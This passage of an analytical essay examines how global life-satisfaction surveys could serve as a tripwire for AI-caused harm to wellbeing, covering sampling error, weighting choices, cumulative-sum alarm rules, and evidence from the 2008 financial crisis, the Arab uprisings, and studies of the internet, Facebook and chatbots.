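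$$\Delta M = \sum_c p_c\, s_c\, \Delta W_c$$

Looking at changes removes any constant shift in how a country's people answer, but not differences in how much of the scale they use. If people in one country squeeze their answers into half the range that others use, a fall of 0.4 there will look like 0.2. Comparing changes therefore requires roughly equal loadings, the level of invariance that the 65-nation study mostly supported. But the study surveyed each country only once, so it can't show whether the intercepts stay the same over time.

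It is a serious problem if the way a country's people use the answer scale changes over time. India has about 18% of the world's people. If Indians began to answer one point lower because of a new translation or a change in manners, the population-weighted world average would fall by 0.18 points, almost enough to set off the example trigger of 0.2.

Even constant biases can move the world average if countries' weights change. Suppose the world average is 5.3 and China, with about a sixth of the world's people and a score of 6.07, drops out of the survey for a year. The average for everyone else is about 5.15, so the published figure falls by 0.15 although nobody's answer has changed. To avoid this, the rules could require analysts to calculate the change within each country surveyed in both periods, then combine those changes using fixed weights.

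### How one country's gain can hide another's loss

The choice of weights is partly a moral one. Weighting by population counts every person equally, which seems right if the aim is to protect people, but it makes about a third of the result depend on surveys in India and China. Weighting every country equally gives Iceland as much influence as India. With 147 countries weighted this way, 30 would have to lose a full point before the average fell by 0.2, and a disaster confined to India would barely change it.

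Weighting countries by population can also hide a disaster in one of them. Suppose AI lowered the average score in the United States by two points, a larger fall than almost any country has suffered since 2006–2010. Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so the world average would drop by only 0.08 points. A half-point gain in India would more than cancel that drop. This could easily happen if AI harmed workers in the countries that adopted it first while incomes kept rising elsewhere.

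Counting people at or below a threshold detects some declines that a mean misses. If a tenth of the population falls from 5 to 3 while everyone else gains 0.25 points on average, the mean rises by 0.025, but the share of people at 4 or below rises by as much as ten percentage points. If the worst-off matter most, the share is the better warning. But it doesn't change when someone falls from 9 to 6 or from 4 to 1.

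A worldwide threshold also raises the problem of comparing levels between countries again. If people in one country politely add a point to their answers, they have to be a point worse off than people elsewhere before they fall below the threshold. One solution is to give each country its own threshold, set near the score that separated its least satisfied tenth from everyone else in the baseline years. With only eleven possible answers, the share below it would rarely be exactly a tenth, but that matters little if the threshold stays fixed.

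### Who is missing

About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and Gallup doesn't interview them. The Global Flourishing Study interviews only people 18 and older. If AI mainly harmed young children, for example by replacing their friendships or weakening their schooling, their answers wouldn't enter the ladder average until years later. Their parents' unhappiness might lower the average sooner, but parents don't always notice what is wrong.

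War removes people from the data just when their lives get worse. Gallup leaves out areas too dangerous for its interviewers, and refugees may no longer count towards the country they fled. A national average can stay steady, or even rise, because the people who are worst off are no longer surveyed. Irregular surveys in poor countries cause a milder version of this problem, since an old score may be used for a bad year.

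China is the largest uncertainty. It has a published ladder score for 2023 to 2025, but a three-year average can use fewer than three surveys, and the 2023 survey was online. A tripwire would need a rule for any year without a comparable Chinese survey. The Global Flourishing Study might eventually provide a check. Its first wave covered Hong Kong but not mainland China, which has since joined, according to the country list in *Demographic and socio-economic variation in arts engagement across 22 countries*. Because the study follows the same people, a steady national bias has little effect on its trends, although dropouts could still distort them.

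### Why a UN expert group could not agree on one number

The United Nations recently faced a related problem. In 2025 the Secretary-General appointed 14 experts, the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, to find measures of progress that could stand beside GDP. In May the group's report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), recommended a dashboard of 31 indicators. They include life satisfaction, the share of people who felt lonely for much of the previous day, life expectancy, homicides, air pollution and the wealth of the richest 1%.

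The experts also wanted a headline number, because a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall when some indicators rise and others fall. They considered household income adjusted for inequality, and a broader version that would also subtract for poor health or a poor environment. Despite long discussions, they did not agree on either.

The group explains that any such number is contentious because somebody has to decide how much health is worth a given amount of income, and no method of deciding has general support. Equal weights are simple but arbitrary. Weights derived from statistical patterns conceal the value judgements behind them, while weights chosen by experts or the public depend on who takes part and how the organisers word the question. Weights based on people's own preferences are more principled, but those preferences are hard to measure.

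Measuring life satisfaction avoids part of this dispute, because people weigh health and income for themselves. But it doesn't settle how much one person's loss should count against another's gain, and a government that expected restrictions would have a reason to argue for weights that favored it.

The group's recommendations have gone to the General Assembly, where member states are to agree on a plan, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026). If governments adopted the dashboard, more countries would ask about life satisfaction in their own surveys, and a global average would depend less on Gallup. The group classes subjective wellbeing among the indicators that have agreed methods but aren't yet produced regularly by countries. It wants new figures at least once a year, but several of the dashboard's indicators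 arrive two to four years late.

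## How large a fall could be detected, and how soon?

A survey of 1,000 people gives a slightly different average each time, even if nobody's life has changed. The example tripwire goes off when the world average stays 0.2 points below its baseline for two years. Whether this works depends on how large a fall chance alone could produce, and on how many months pass before anyone sees the figures.

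### What a national survey can show

The earlier standard error of 0.063 for a national average was based on answers having a standard deviation of 2 points. That fits the United States, but answers vary more in some other countries, so 2.4 is a more cautious assumption. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people, the standard error is then 2.4/√1000 = 0.076.

Gallup's samples are less precise than this. Weighting makes some people's answers count more than others', and interviewers who visit homes talk to neighbours, who tend to resemble each other. Statisticians express each loss of precision as a design effect, the factor by which it increases the variance:

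$$\text{SE} = \frac{\text{SD}}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{D_w D_c}, \qquad D_c = 1 + (c-1)\rho$$

Here *D*<sub>w</sub> is the design effect of weighting, *D*<sub>c</sub> is the design effect of clustering, *c* is the number of interviews in each small area, and ρ measures how similar neighbours' answers are. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) gives an example in which *c* = 10 and ρ = 0.1, which makes *D*<sub>c</sub> 1.9. Gallup's *Country Data Set Details* (2025) lists 2024 values of *D*<sub>w</sub> of 1.37 for Australia and 2.44 for Germany. These figures leave out clustering, so the margins of error listed with them are too small for countries where Gallup visits homes.

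With a weighting effect of 1.4, the standard error is about 0.09 in a country surveyed by phone and 0.12 in one surveyed at home. 0.1 is a reasonable round figure for both.

A comparison of two years contains the error of both, so the standard error of the change is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14. To be significant at the usual 95% level, a measured change has to be 1.96 times that, or 0.28 points. A real fall of 0.28 would be detected only half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured fall as to enlarge it. For an 80% chance of detection, the real fall has to be about 0.4.

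Larger samples would make smaller changes detectable. The OECD wants at least 2,000 respondents, and ideally 5,000 or more, partly so that analysts can compare groups within a country. The smallest detectable yearly change would be 0.20 points with 2,000 respondents and 0.12 with 5,000.

These figures allow for chance in who gets picked, but not for differences in who agrees to answer. In 2025 the median response rate was 3% in Northern and Western Europe and 4% in Eastern Asia, compared with 73% in Southern Africa. Suppose a fifth of a population is lonely and scores 2 points lower than everyone else. If lonely people became less willing to pick up the phone, and their share of the sample fell from 20% to 15%, the measured average would rise by 0.1 points. Weighting by age and gender wouldn't correct this unless loneliness varied with age or gender. Interviewing more people wouldn't correct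 it either.

### What the world average can show

The world average is more precise than any national one, because errors in different countries partly cancel out:

$$\text{SE}(M) = \sqrt{\sum_c p_c^2\,\text{SE}_c^2}$$

where *p* is a country's share of the world's people. India and China dominate this sum. If Gallup interviewed 1,000 people in every country, a yearly change in the world average would have to reach about 0.075 points to stand out. In fact Gallup interviewed more than 3,000 people in each of those two countries in 2025, which lowers the figure to about 0.05.

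Part of that gain may not be real. The Chinese respondents came from volunteer web panels, so nobody knows how likely any person was to be included. Lloyd's Register Foundation warns against treating the uncertainty range for such a sample as an ordinary margin of error. If the panel's average were off by 0.3 points in one year, the world average would be off by 0.05.

Sampling error alone would almost never trigger the example tripwire, because a fall of 0.2 is about eight times the standard error of a yearly change in the world average. A false alarm would have to come from something else, such as a new survey method or a change in how people use the scale.

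The bigger problem is that a loss in one country hardly moves the world average. A one-point fall among all Americans would lower it by about 0.04, which is too small to detect even with the larger samples. In the American series, the same fall would be seven times the standard error of a yearly change, too large to attribute to chance.

Monitoring each country separately would catch such losses, but if 140 countries each had a trigger at a fall of 0.28 points, chance alone would cause three or four false alarms a year. Raising the trigger to 0.45 points would cut this to about one per decade across all the countries. The higher trigger would still catch a one-point fall almost every time, but it would miss most falls of 0.3 points.

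### False alarms and misses

The same trade-off exists within a single country. The table shows the effect of different trigger levels for a country with 1,000 interviews a year, counting only falls.

| Yearly fall that sets off the trigger | False alarms in an ordinary year | At least one false alarm in ten years | Chance of missing a real fall of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 5% | 40% | 32% |
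| 0.33 | 1% | 10% | 58% |
| 0.44 | 0.1% | 1% | 83% |

With a false alarm rate of 5% a year, the chance of getting through ten years without a false alarm is only 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. (This treats the years as independent, which is not quite true because each year's survey is used in two comparisons.) Lowering the rate to 0.1% nearly eliminates false alarms, but the trigger then misses five out of six real falls of 0.3.

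The right balance between sensitivity and false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. A false alarm every couple of decades would do little harm if it only required a panel to spend a few months reviewing the data. But if an alarm halted the release of every new AI model, a single false one could cost billions and leave governments unwilling to act on the next alarm.

### Adding up small falls

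A trigger that looks at one year at a time ignores a run of slightly bad years. Factories had a similar problem with machines that drifted slowly out of adjustment, and in the 1950s statisticians developed the cumulative-sum rule to deal with it. The rule keeps a running total of how far each result falls short of the baseline:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + (B - M_t) - k)$$

*B* is the baseline and *M* is this year's average. Subtracting the allowance *k* each year keeps trivial shortfalls from building up. The running total, *S*, never goes below zero, so good years can't offset later bad ones. The alarm goes off when *S* passes a limit, *h*.

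Here is an invented country with a baseline of 6.00, an allowance of 0.05 and a limit of 0.30.

| Year | Average | Shortfall | Shortfall minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.93 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 5.88 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 5.91 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 5.84 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 5.86 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

The alarm went off in year six. The largest drop from one year to the next was 0.12, and the average never fell 0.2 below the baseline, so neither a yearly-change rule nor the example tripwire would have gone off.

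With a standard error of 0.1, these settings would produce a false alarm about once in 120 years and catch a lasting fall of 0.1 points after about six years on average. A rule that compared each year separately with the baseline, with the same false-alarm rate, would take about twelve years. The cumulative rule would also catch the slow harm that both simpler rules missed in the earlier model of adaptation. Ignoring sampling noise, the running total would pass 0.30 in the sixth year.

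The rule's weakness is that it adds up measurement errors as well as real falls. A new survey method that lowered every answer by 0.1 would eventually set it off, and a baseline that was too high could do the same. If the baseline is an average of three years with 1,000 interviews each, its standard error is 0.058, and a baseline that was too high by chance could cancel the whole allowance. A tripwire that used this rule would need an unusually large sample in the baseline years.

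### The financial crisis and the misplaced question

The best test of these ideas comes from the United States, where Gallup began phoning 1,000 adults every day in January 2008 to ask about the ladder and how they had felt the day before. Deaton's *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* (2012) used three years of these interviews, about a million in all, to see how wellbeing responded to the worst economic shock in decades. Unemployment rose from 4.8% in April 2008 to 10.6% in January 2010, and 60% of households lost wealth between 2007 and 2009.

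The results were puzzling at first. The average ladder score fell during 2008, but by the spring of 2009 it was higher than before the crisis, even though unemployment was still rising. The largest single change was a jump on 6 April 2009, when nothing notable happened. Income growth could have explained the jump only if American GDP per head had more than doubled.

The cause was the questionnaire, in which Gallup had been asking about politics, for example whether people approved of the president, just before the ladder question. In January 2009 it began asking the political questions of a random half of the sample, and that half rated their lives about 0.6 points lower than the other half. The difference was about as large as the fall in the uncorrected average during 2008. Unemployed people scored about 0.8 points below people with full-time jobs, so three-quarters of the population would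 have had to lose their jobs to lower the average as much.

On 6 April Gallup inserted a question about whether people were satisfied with their personal lives, to draw their attention away from politics before they reached the ladder. The gap between the two halves shrank to less than 0.1, and the average jumped. After Gallup cut the political questions from two to one in August, the gap disappeared.

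To work out what had actually happened in 2008, when everyone was asked the political questions, Deaton used people's answers about their standard of living, which closely tracked the ladder. These answers also needed correcting, because people who had been asked about politics were 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living, even though that question came about 16 questions later in the interview.

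The corrected average was 7.07 in January 2008 and 6.99 in December 2010, a fall of only 0.08. This is close to what the comparison between individuals predicts. If another 5% of people become unemployed and incomes fall by 5%, then

$$0.05 \times 0.82 + 0.05 \times 0.41 \approx 0.06$$

where 0.82 is the gap between unemployed and full-time workers after allowing for income and other differences, and 0.41 is the effect of income (measured as a logarithm). Unemployment did great damage to the people it hit, but 95% of the population were not among them.

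By the same arithmetic, AI would have to put about a quarter of all adults out of work to lower the average by 0.2 through job losses alone. Lost income and fear among people still in work would reduce that share, but a tripwire based on the average would still react to mass unemployment very late.

The average did fall sharply in the autumn of 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and worry and stress rose. But life evaluations followed the stock market much more closely than unemployment. After Deaton adjusted for share prices, ladder scores were slightly higher in months with higher unemployment. Most Americans own no shares, directly or indirectly, so the most likely explanation is that investors and survey respondents were reacting to the same frightening news. By the end of 2010 the mood had largely recovered, though unemployment was still about twice as high as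 before the crisis. Deaton concluded that such measures pick up reactions to dramatic events but miss changes in people's material circumstances.

That may be a little harsh. Fear is bad for people while it lasts, and a small fall in the average was the correct result for a shock that put one adult in twenty out of work. But Deaton is surely right that the survey was a poor way to follow the recession. The order of the questions had an effect three times as large as the example trigger, and it went unnoticed for a year in one of the best-funded surveys in the world. Gallup could measure the effect only because it had split the sample at random. This explains the OECD's advice to keep these questions away from politics and to introduce them with a short buffer text. If the survey is used as a tripwire, nobody should be able to change anything that comes before the ladder question without first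 testing the change on a randomly split sample.

### Egypt and Tunisia before the uprisings

Surveys did much better in two countries where economic data were reassuring. In Egypt, the share of people who counted as thriving fell from 29% in 2005 to 12% in 2010, while GDP per person kept growing. In Tunisia, the share who were thriving fell by 10 percentage points between 2008 and 2010. Mass protests brought down both governments in early 2011.

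Sampling error can't explain the Egyptian fall. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 Egyptians in 2005 and 2,000 in 2010, so the standard error of the change was about 2 percentage points, and the fall was 17 points. According to HuffPost's *Egyptian, Tunisian Well-Being Dropped As GDP Rose*, the largest part came between 2007 and 2008, so it could have served as a warning more than two years before the protests. A World Bank blog post describes similar declines in Yemen and Bahrain, which also saw unrest.

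But nobody treated the figures as a warning in time. Clifton and Morales reported them for Gallup in *Egyptians', Tunisians' Well-Being Plummets Despite GDP Gains*, after Tunisia's government had fallen and when Egypt's protests were in their ninth day. This is a fair argument for a tripwire, since a rule fixed in advance would have forced somebody to look at the numbers in 2008.

The Arab uprisings are also a case chosen with hindsight, so they are weak evidence that a fall in wellbeing reliably comes before some larger disaster. Testing the signal would require counting the countries where wellbeing fell and no uprising followed, and there are probably many. Helliwell and colleagues found significant falls in 15 Western industrial countries, none of which had a revolution. A tripwire on AI doesn't have to predict revolutions, though, and a fall in wellbeing is worth investigating for its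 own sake.

The choice of measure may have mattered too. Whether people count as thriving depends partly on how they expect their lives to be in five years, so the share thriving can fall because people lose hope, before their lives get worse. That share could therefore be a faster signal than the average rating people give their lives today, but it would also be more sensitive to alarming headlines about AI.

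### Lebanon and Afghanistan

Some falls are so large that almost any rule would catch them. Lebanon's average is now 3.72, and its drop since 2006–2010 is the third largest in the world, after Afghanistan's and Malawi's. The true average may be even lower, because in 2024 Gallup left out areas with about 10% of the population, including the Beirut suburbs that Hezbollah strictly controlled and some places near the Israeli border.

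Afghanistan's average score fell by almost 2.7 points, to 1.45, between the 2013 and 2026 World Happiness Reports. This is the largest national fall in the data, and a national trigger would almost certainly detect it. But because Afghans are only about 0.5% of the world's people, the fall lowered the population-weighted world average by little more than 0.01 points.

A rule based on the published three-year averages would have detected such collapses late. If a country's score drops by 0.9 points in one year and stays there, the three-year average falls by 0.3 in each of the next three reports. A trigger set at a yearly fall of 0.45 would therefore never go off using the averages, though it would go off at once using single-year figures.

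### What the OECD means by early warning

The OECD describes wellbeing data as an "early warning sign", referring mainly to the links between people's answers and their later health, work and voting. The studies it cites also cover success in education and deaths of despair (from suicide, drugs or alcohol).

Much of this evidence compares individuals. A person who reports low satisfaction is more likely to fall ill, but it doesn't follow that a country's illness rate will rise after its average satisfaction drops by 0.2. Deaton makes the same point about income, which explains much of the difference in satisfaction between people and between countries but changes a single country's average very little over a few years. The evidence on voting and unrest is closer to what a tripwire would require, because elections and uprisings involve whole societies.

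This kind of warning would be useful if AI made people miserable first and ill or politically extreme later, because governments could then act before the worse harm arrived. But the survey could still be slow to detect the misery itself.

### How long the figures take

Gallup's interviews for 2024 began in Malta on 10 April and were still going on in Ethiopia on 29 November. Gallup's January 2025 list of surveys had no 2024 entry for India or China, although it may have added them later. A world average due at the start of 2025 would therefore have lacked 2024 data from the two most populous countries.

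The World Happiness Report usually comes out in March. The 2026 edition, which includes the 2025 interviews, appeared on 19 March, according to the think tank IISD. Suppose Gallup surveys a country every May and a harm begins in June 2025. The first interviews to reflect it take place in May 2026, and their results appear in the March 2027 report, 21 months after the harm began. If the rule requires two bad years, it triggers in March 2028, after 33 months.

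Most of this delay comes from how often people are interviewed and how the results are released, so more funding could reduce it. Gallup surveyed Egypt and Tunisia twice in 2010 and published the autumn round's results a little over three months after the last interview.

National statistics offices could detect a fall even sooner. The OECD recommends more than one survey a year where possible. Some offices already ask every quarter, which proved useful during the pandemic and the rise in living costs that followed, and lets them report wellbeing alongside GDP and employment. With 5,000 respondents a quarter, a fall of 0.12 points from the same quarter a year earlier could be detected. Comparing the same quarters matters most for questions about feelings, since Americans report much better moods around Christmas. But if each test had a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false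 alarm in ten years would be 87% with quarterly tests, compared with 40% with annual ones, so each quarterly test would have to be stricter.

### Tweets and searches

Social media posts and internet searches are available within hours, and researchers have tried to estimate wellbeing from both. The simplest method counts happy and unhappy words. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared 1.5 billion tweets from 1,208 American counties with 1.7 million Gallup phone interviews. Word counts gave inconsistent results because people in different places use the same words differently. Removing three very common words improved the results noticeably. Models trained on the survey data did better, with a correlation of up to 0.64 with the Gallup figures.

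That is impressive for free data, but it leaves more than half of the differences between counties unexplained. It also shows only that we can use tweets to distinguish happier places from unhappier ones. A tripwire has to detect whether the same place is becoming less happy over time.

In *Well-being through the lens of the internet*, Algan, Murtin and colleagues (2019) trained a model on Google search volumes and Gallup's weekly American wellbeing figures. The model successfully estimated most of the wellbeing measures for up to a year beyond its training data. Searches about finding a job, civic participation and healthy habits were among the most consistent predictors.

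Google Flu Trends is a reason to be careful. It used Google searches to estimate how many Americans had flu, and its early estimates matched official figures well. But *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer and colleagues, 2014) found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Part of the problem was that Google kept changing its search engine, which changed what people searched for.

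AI makes that problem worse. People who used to type their worries into a search engine may now take them to a chatbot, so searches about loneliness could fall while loneliness rises. Any such model would need regular retraining on new survey answers, and could become inaccurate between updates. It would be safest for a statistics office to use the model to decide when to run an extra survey, since a false alarm would then lead only to a few thousand unnecessary interviews.

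## Could a fall be traced to AI?

If the world average fell by 0.2 points and stayed there, investigators would want to compare it with the average in a world without AI:

$$\text{effect of AI} = M_{\text{with AI}} - M_{\text{without AI}}$$

Surveys can measure wellbeing, but not what it would have been without AI. To estimate that, investigators need people whom AI has not affected, and those people are getting hard to find because companies release new models in many countries at once.

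Other causes, such as wars, prices and elections, can hide harm caused by AI as well as be mistaken for it. If AI lowered the average by 0.3 points while cheaper food raised it by 0.2, the measured average would fall by only 0.1, which would not set off the example tripwire.

### What wellbeing researchers think

In February 2025 the World Wellbeing Panel, a group of academics who study wellbeing, asked its members about AI. *Artificial intelligence and wellbeing* (Barrington-Leigh, Beatton and colleagues, 2025) reports the 26 answers.

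| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has, overall, improved human wellbeing since 2000 | 4 | 17 | 5 |
| Strong government regulation is critical if AI is to be good for wellbeing | 14 | 8 | 4 |

Members chose the middle answer to the first statement for different reasons. David Blanchflower wrote that there was little evidence either way. Mohsen Joshanloo thought AI's effect was too entangled with other changes since 2000 to assess on its own. Arthur Grimes thought the effect was trivial, because AI had not materially changed people's relationships, health, living standards or freedom. Members also disagreed about what counted as AI. Many included the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, while Conal Smith took the question to be about language models.

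Paul Frijters guessed that AI had not helped, partly because wellbeing had declined since 2010, as AI was maturing. A tripwire would invite the same reasoning, but people could use it to blame AI for anything else that went wrong after 2010. Whether wellbeing has declined also depends on the measure, since ladder scores have risen in most countries.

The panel answered almost two years ago, when AI was much less capable, so its views are a poor guide to what AI is doing now. The research has not caught up either. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 768 studies of AI and wellbeing, broadly defined, from searches up to the end of 2024. About 46% of the studies portrayed AI as harmful and 44% as beneficial. More than half were conceptual and did not measure any effects. Hardly any looked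 at subjective wellbeing, and many of those that did were testing tools designed to improve it.

### The spread of the internet

The internet is the closest precedent. It reached most of the world within about two decades, and Gallup surveyed people about their lives for most of that time.

Vuorre and Przybylski (2023) compared yearly figures for internet use with Gallup interviews of 2,434,203 people in 168 countries, from 2005 to 2022, to see whether a country's wellbeing changed as more of its people went online. They found practically no relationship. The probability was more than 99.9% that a typical year's growth in internet use predicted a change of less than 0.1 standard deviations in life evaluations, and the same was true of positive and negative feelings.

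That definition of "practically none" is too loose for a tripwire, though sensible for most purposes. In their data, 0.1 standard deviations of life evaluation is about 0.14 points on the ladder, so a loss of that size every year would exceed the example trigger of 0.2 in the second year. Most of their estimates were far smaller, but small effects also add up. A typical year's growth in mobile broadband predicted a rise of about 0.04 ladder points, which they count as equivalent to zero. Over ten years, that would total almost 0.4 points.

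The model also allows for a steady trend in wellbeing over time, which is reasonable because many other things were changing too. But a technology that spreads steadily would have a fairly steady effect, and the model would treat much of that effect as part of the trend. The results also differed a lot between countries. Internet use was associated with higher life evaluations in 41 countries and lower ones in 32, and the direction was unclear in the other 92.

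*Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries* (2023), by the same researchers, combined Facebook's own user figures with Gallup interviews of 946,798 people. Between 2008 and 2019, the share of people aged 13 to 34 who used Facebook daily rose from 4% to 70% in the average country. On a scale from 0 to 100, life evaluations were 0.01 points higher for each extra percentage point of daily users, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.04. Multiplying that interval by the 66-point rise gives a range from a loss of 0.13 points to a gain of 0.26 on the 0 to 10 ladder. Even with almost a million interviews, the study could not show whether Facebook's arrival had made young people slightly less satisfied or somewhat more satisfied.

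Their third study, *A Multiverse Analysis of the Associations Between Internet Use and Well-Being* (2024), compared people with and without internet access in the same country. Those with access rated their lives about 0.85 points higher on the ladder. Vuorre and Przybylski then ran the comparison in 33,792 ways, varying the measure of wellbeing, the group studied, and which of six other factors, such as income and health, they controlled for. In 84.9% of these analyses, internet users were better off by a statistically significant margin. They were significantly worse off in only 0.4%, all of which measured satisfaction with their community. The typical difference on the ladder was 0.4 points.

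This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice among those six factors, but weak evidence that the internet makes people happier, as Vuorre and Przybylski stress. If sociable people are both happier and more eager to get online, that would bias all 33,792 analyses in the same way.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

A better way to find a cause is to study a technology that reached similar people at different times. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college before opening to the general public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin's *Social Media and Mental Health* matched the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges with a long-running survey of students' mental health.

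They used a method called difference-in-differences, which in its simplest form is

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{with Facebook}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{without Facebook}}$$

If an index of poor mental health rose by 5 points at colleges that had just got Facebook and by 2 points at colleges that didn't have it yet, the estimated effect of Facebook would be 3 points. Neither a recession that affected all students equally nor a fixed difference between the colleges would change this estimate.

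Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. They calculate that this is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, or equivalent to the number of students with depression rising from 25 in every hundred to 27. The effect was larger for students already at higher risk of mental illness and for those who had had access to Facebook for longer. If ladder scores fell by the same fraction of a standard deviation, the drop would be about 0.17 points.

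The method works only if both groups of colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. Dean Eckles, a researcher who once worked for the company, doubts this in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023). Facebook went to elite universities first and community colleges last, and students at the first colleges to get it already had worse mental health. The gap between the first and last groups was about as large as the estimated effect. Privacy rules also kept the researchers from using exact dates, so they could compare only four broad groups. If they leave out either the first group or the last, the result is no longer statistically significant. Without the first group, the estimated effect falls to 0.059 (standard error 0.040).

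To see why the starting gap matters, suppose 20% of students at one college are depressed and 10% at another, and a stressful year raises both figures by half, to 30% and 15%. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 5 percentage points, although the same thing happened at both colleges.

Braghieri and colleagues reply that the first group had Facebook for longest, so leaving it out could make a real effect look smaller. They also compared students at the same college who had used Facebook for different lengths of time, which avoids the problem of unlike colleges. Eckles doesn't claim the effect is zero, and calls the approach promising compared with most research on the subject. Still, the study covers students using an early version of Facebook that had no news feed for most of the period, so it provides little evidence about teenagers on TikTok.

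### Why the dispute goes on

Most chapters of the World Happiness Report (2026) are about social media, and their conclusions differ. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch argue that social media has harmed adolescents on a scale large enough to affect whole populations. Their evidence includes company documents, experiments, studies like that of Braghieri and colleagues, and surveys of young people, parents and teachers. Another chapter compares three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health, which reached different conclusions. They drew on similar kinds of research but shared less than 1% of their sources.

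The strongest reason to suspect that social media made young people less happy is that their happiness fell in English-speaking countries and Western Europe as they spent more time on it. But young people in Latin America also use it heavily and are doing well, and youth wellbeing has not fallen in the Middle East and North Africa, where use is among the highest in the world. Among 15-year-old girls in Western Europe, those who use social media for more than seven hours a day rate their lives almost a point lower than those who use it for less than one, but there is essentially no difference among boys outside Western Europe.

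Social media may do harm only in some societies, or unhappy teenagers in some societies may spend more time on it. The report's editors conclude that heavy use is an important reason for the decline in some countries. That seems fair, but it is a judgement about how to weigh very different kinds of evidence, and other careful people have weighed it differently.

Some of the disagreement is about what the Gallup data can show. Critics of Vuorre and Przybylski point out that Gallup interviews only about 40 people of each sex and age group per country each year, so a yearly change would have to be close to 0.9 ladder points to stand out from chance. They also object that Facebook chose the 72 countries and the age bands, which group 13-year-olds with 34-year-olds. Przybylski and Vuorre reply in *Where Science Meets Discourse* (2025) that they had already disclosed these limits, had estimated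 results for each country separately, and had never set out to study the mental health of teenage girls. The studies are useful evidence against a large harm to people in general, but they could easily miss a serious harm to one group.

More data might not help unless surveys asked the right questions. Gallup did not begin asking people around the world how much time they spend on social media until 2026. Its *State of the World's Emotional Health 2026* (2026) gives the first results, from 97 countries. People who used social media for half an hour to two hours a day did best on many measures. Heavier users had more negative emotions, while people who used it little or not at all had fewer positive ones and lower life evaluations. Gallup says it cannot tell whether social media use affects wellbeing or wellbeing affects social media use, and it did not ask which platforms people used or what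 they did there. These questions would have been much more useful in 2006, before most people had social media.

### Direct evidence on AI

Research on AI itself is newer, and there is less of it. In 2025 Fang, Liu and colleagues, at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, published a trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT every day for four weeks, randomly assigned to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end and spent less time with others, but they chose how much to use it, so heavier use may not have been the cause. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one makes people lonelier than not using one.

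Four weeks is also a short time to study loneliness, which changes slowly. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that talking to chatbots did not make people less lonely. Following the same people for a year helps to show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. It can't rule out that something else, such as a divorce, leads to both. The researchers tracked major life events, which should help, but they couldn't record every possible cause.

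Trends in a whole population are much harder to interpret. YouGov (2026) found that the share of Australians who were lonely fell from 39% in September 2025 to 29% in May 2026, while more Australians were using chatbots in personal ways. This is weak evidence that chatbots reduced loneliness. Only 15% of Australians said they had shared personal thoughts or feelings with one, so about two-thirds of those people would have had to stop being lonely to account for the whole drop. A ten-point rise in loneliness would have been equally weak evidence against chatbots.

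Giuntella, König and Stella (2025) also used the German household panel to compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI between 2000 and 2020. They found no significant harm to wellbeing or mental health on average. When they used workers' own reports of exposure instead, life and job satisfaction were slightly lower among more exposed workers. Their data end before ChatGPT came out, so they provide little evidence about how current AI affects the people whose jobs it can do.

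None of these studies measured AI's effect on a whole society. That would be hard even with a much larger sample, because so many people already have contact with AI. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet interact socially with AI models such as ChatGPT. Most of the rest presumably know somebody who does.

### When AI affects people who don't use it

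Researchers usually estimate the effect of a technology by comparing people who have it with people who don't. This works badly if the technology also affects those who don't have it. In the table, half the population uses AI, and the average falls by 0.2 in every case.

| Who is harmed | Change for users | Change for non-users | Users minus non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only users | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
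| Everyone equally | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Only non-users | 0 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

If AI harmed only its users, for example by making them dependent on a chatbot, comparing users with non-users would reveal the harm. If it harmed everyone equally, perhaps because nobody could trust what they read any more, the comparison would show no difference. If workers who used AI took customers from those who didn't, AI would look beneficial even though average wellbeing fell.

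Social media seems to have effects like these. In the World Happiness Report, Cass Sunstein describes a study in which many young people would want a lot of money to give up Instagram or TikTok, but would also pay to remove the platforms from their whole community. They use the platforms because their friends do, and someone who quits alone may feel left out, even if everyone would be happier quitting together. Another chapter, on 30 European countries, found that internet use was associated with higher wellbeing when few of a person's peers used social media, and with lower wellbeing when many did.

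**Randomised access.** The most reliable way to learn what AI does to an individual is to decide by lottery who gets it. The two groups are then alike on average in everything else, including things nobody has thought to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 ladder points, a trial needs about 1,600 people in each group, which a large company or government could easily afford. But the trial misses any harm that falls on both groups, and knowing which group they are in may affect people's answers. Trials also become harder to run once most people already use AI, because researchers would have to pay some of them to stop. Economists have paid people to stop using Facebook and found that they felt better, but the breaks lasted only one to twelve weeks.

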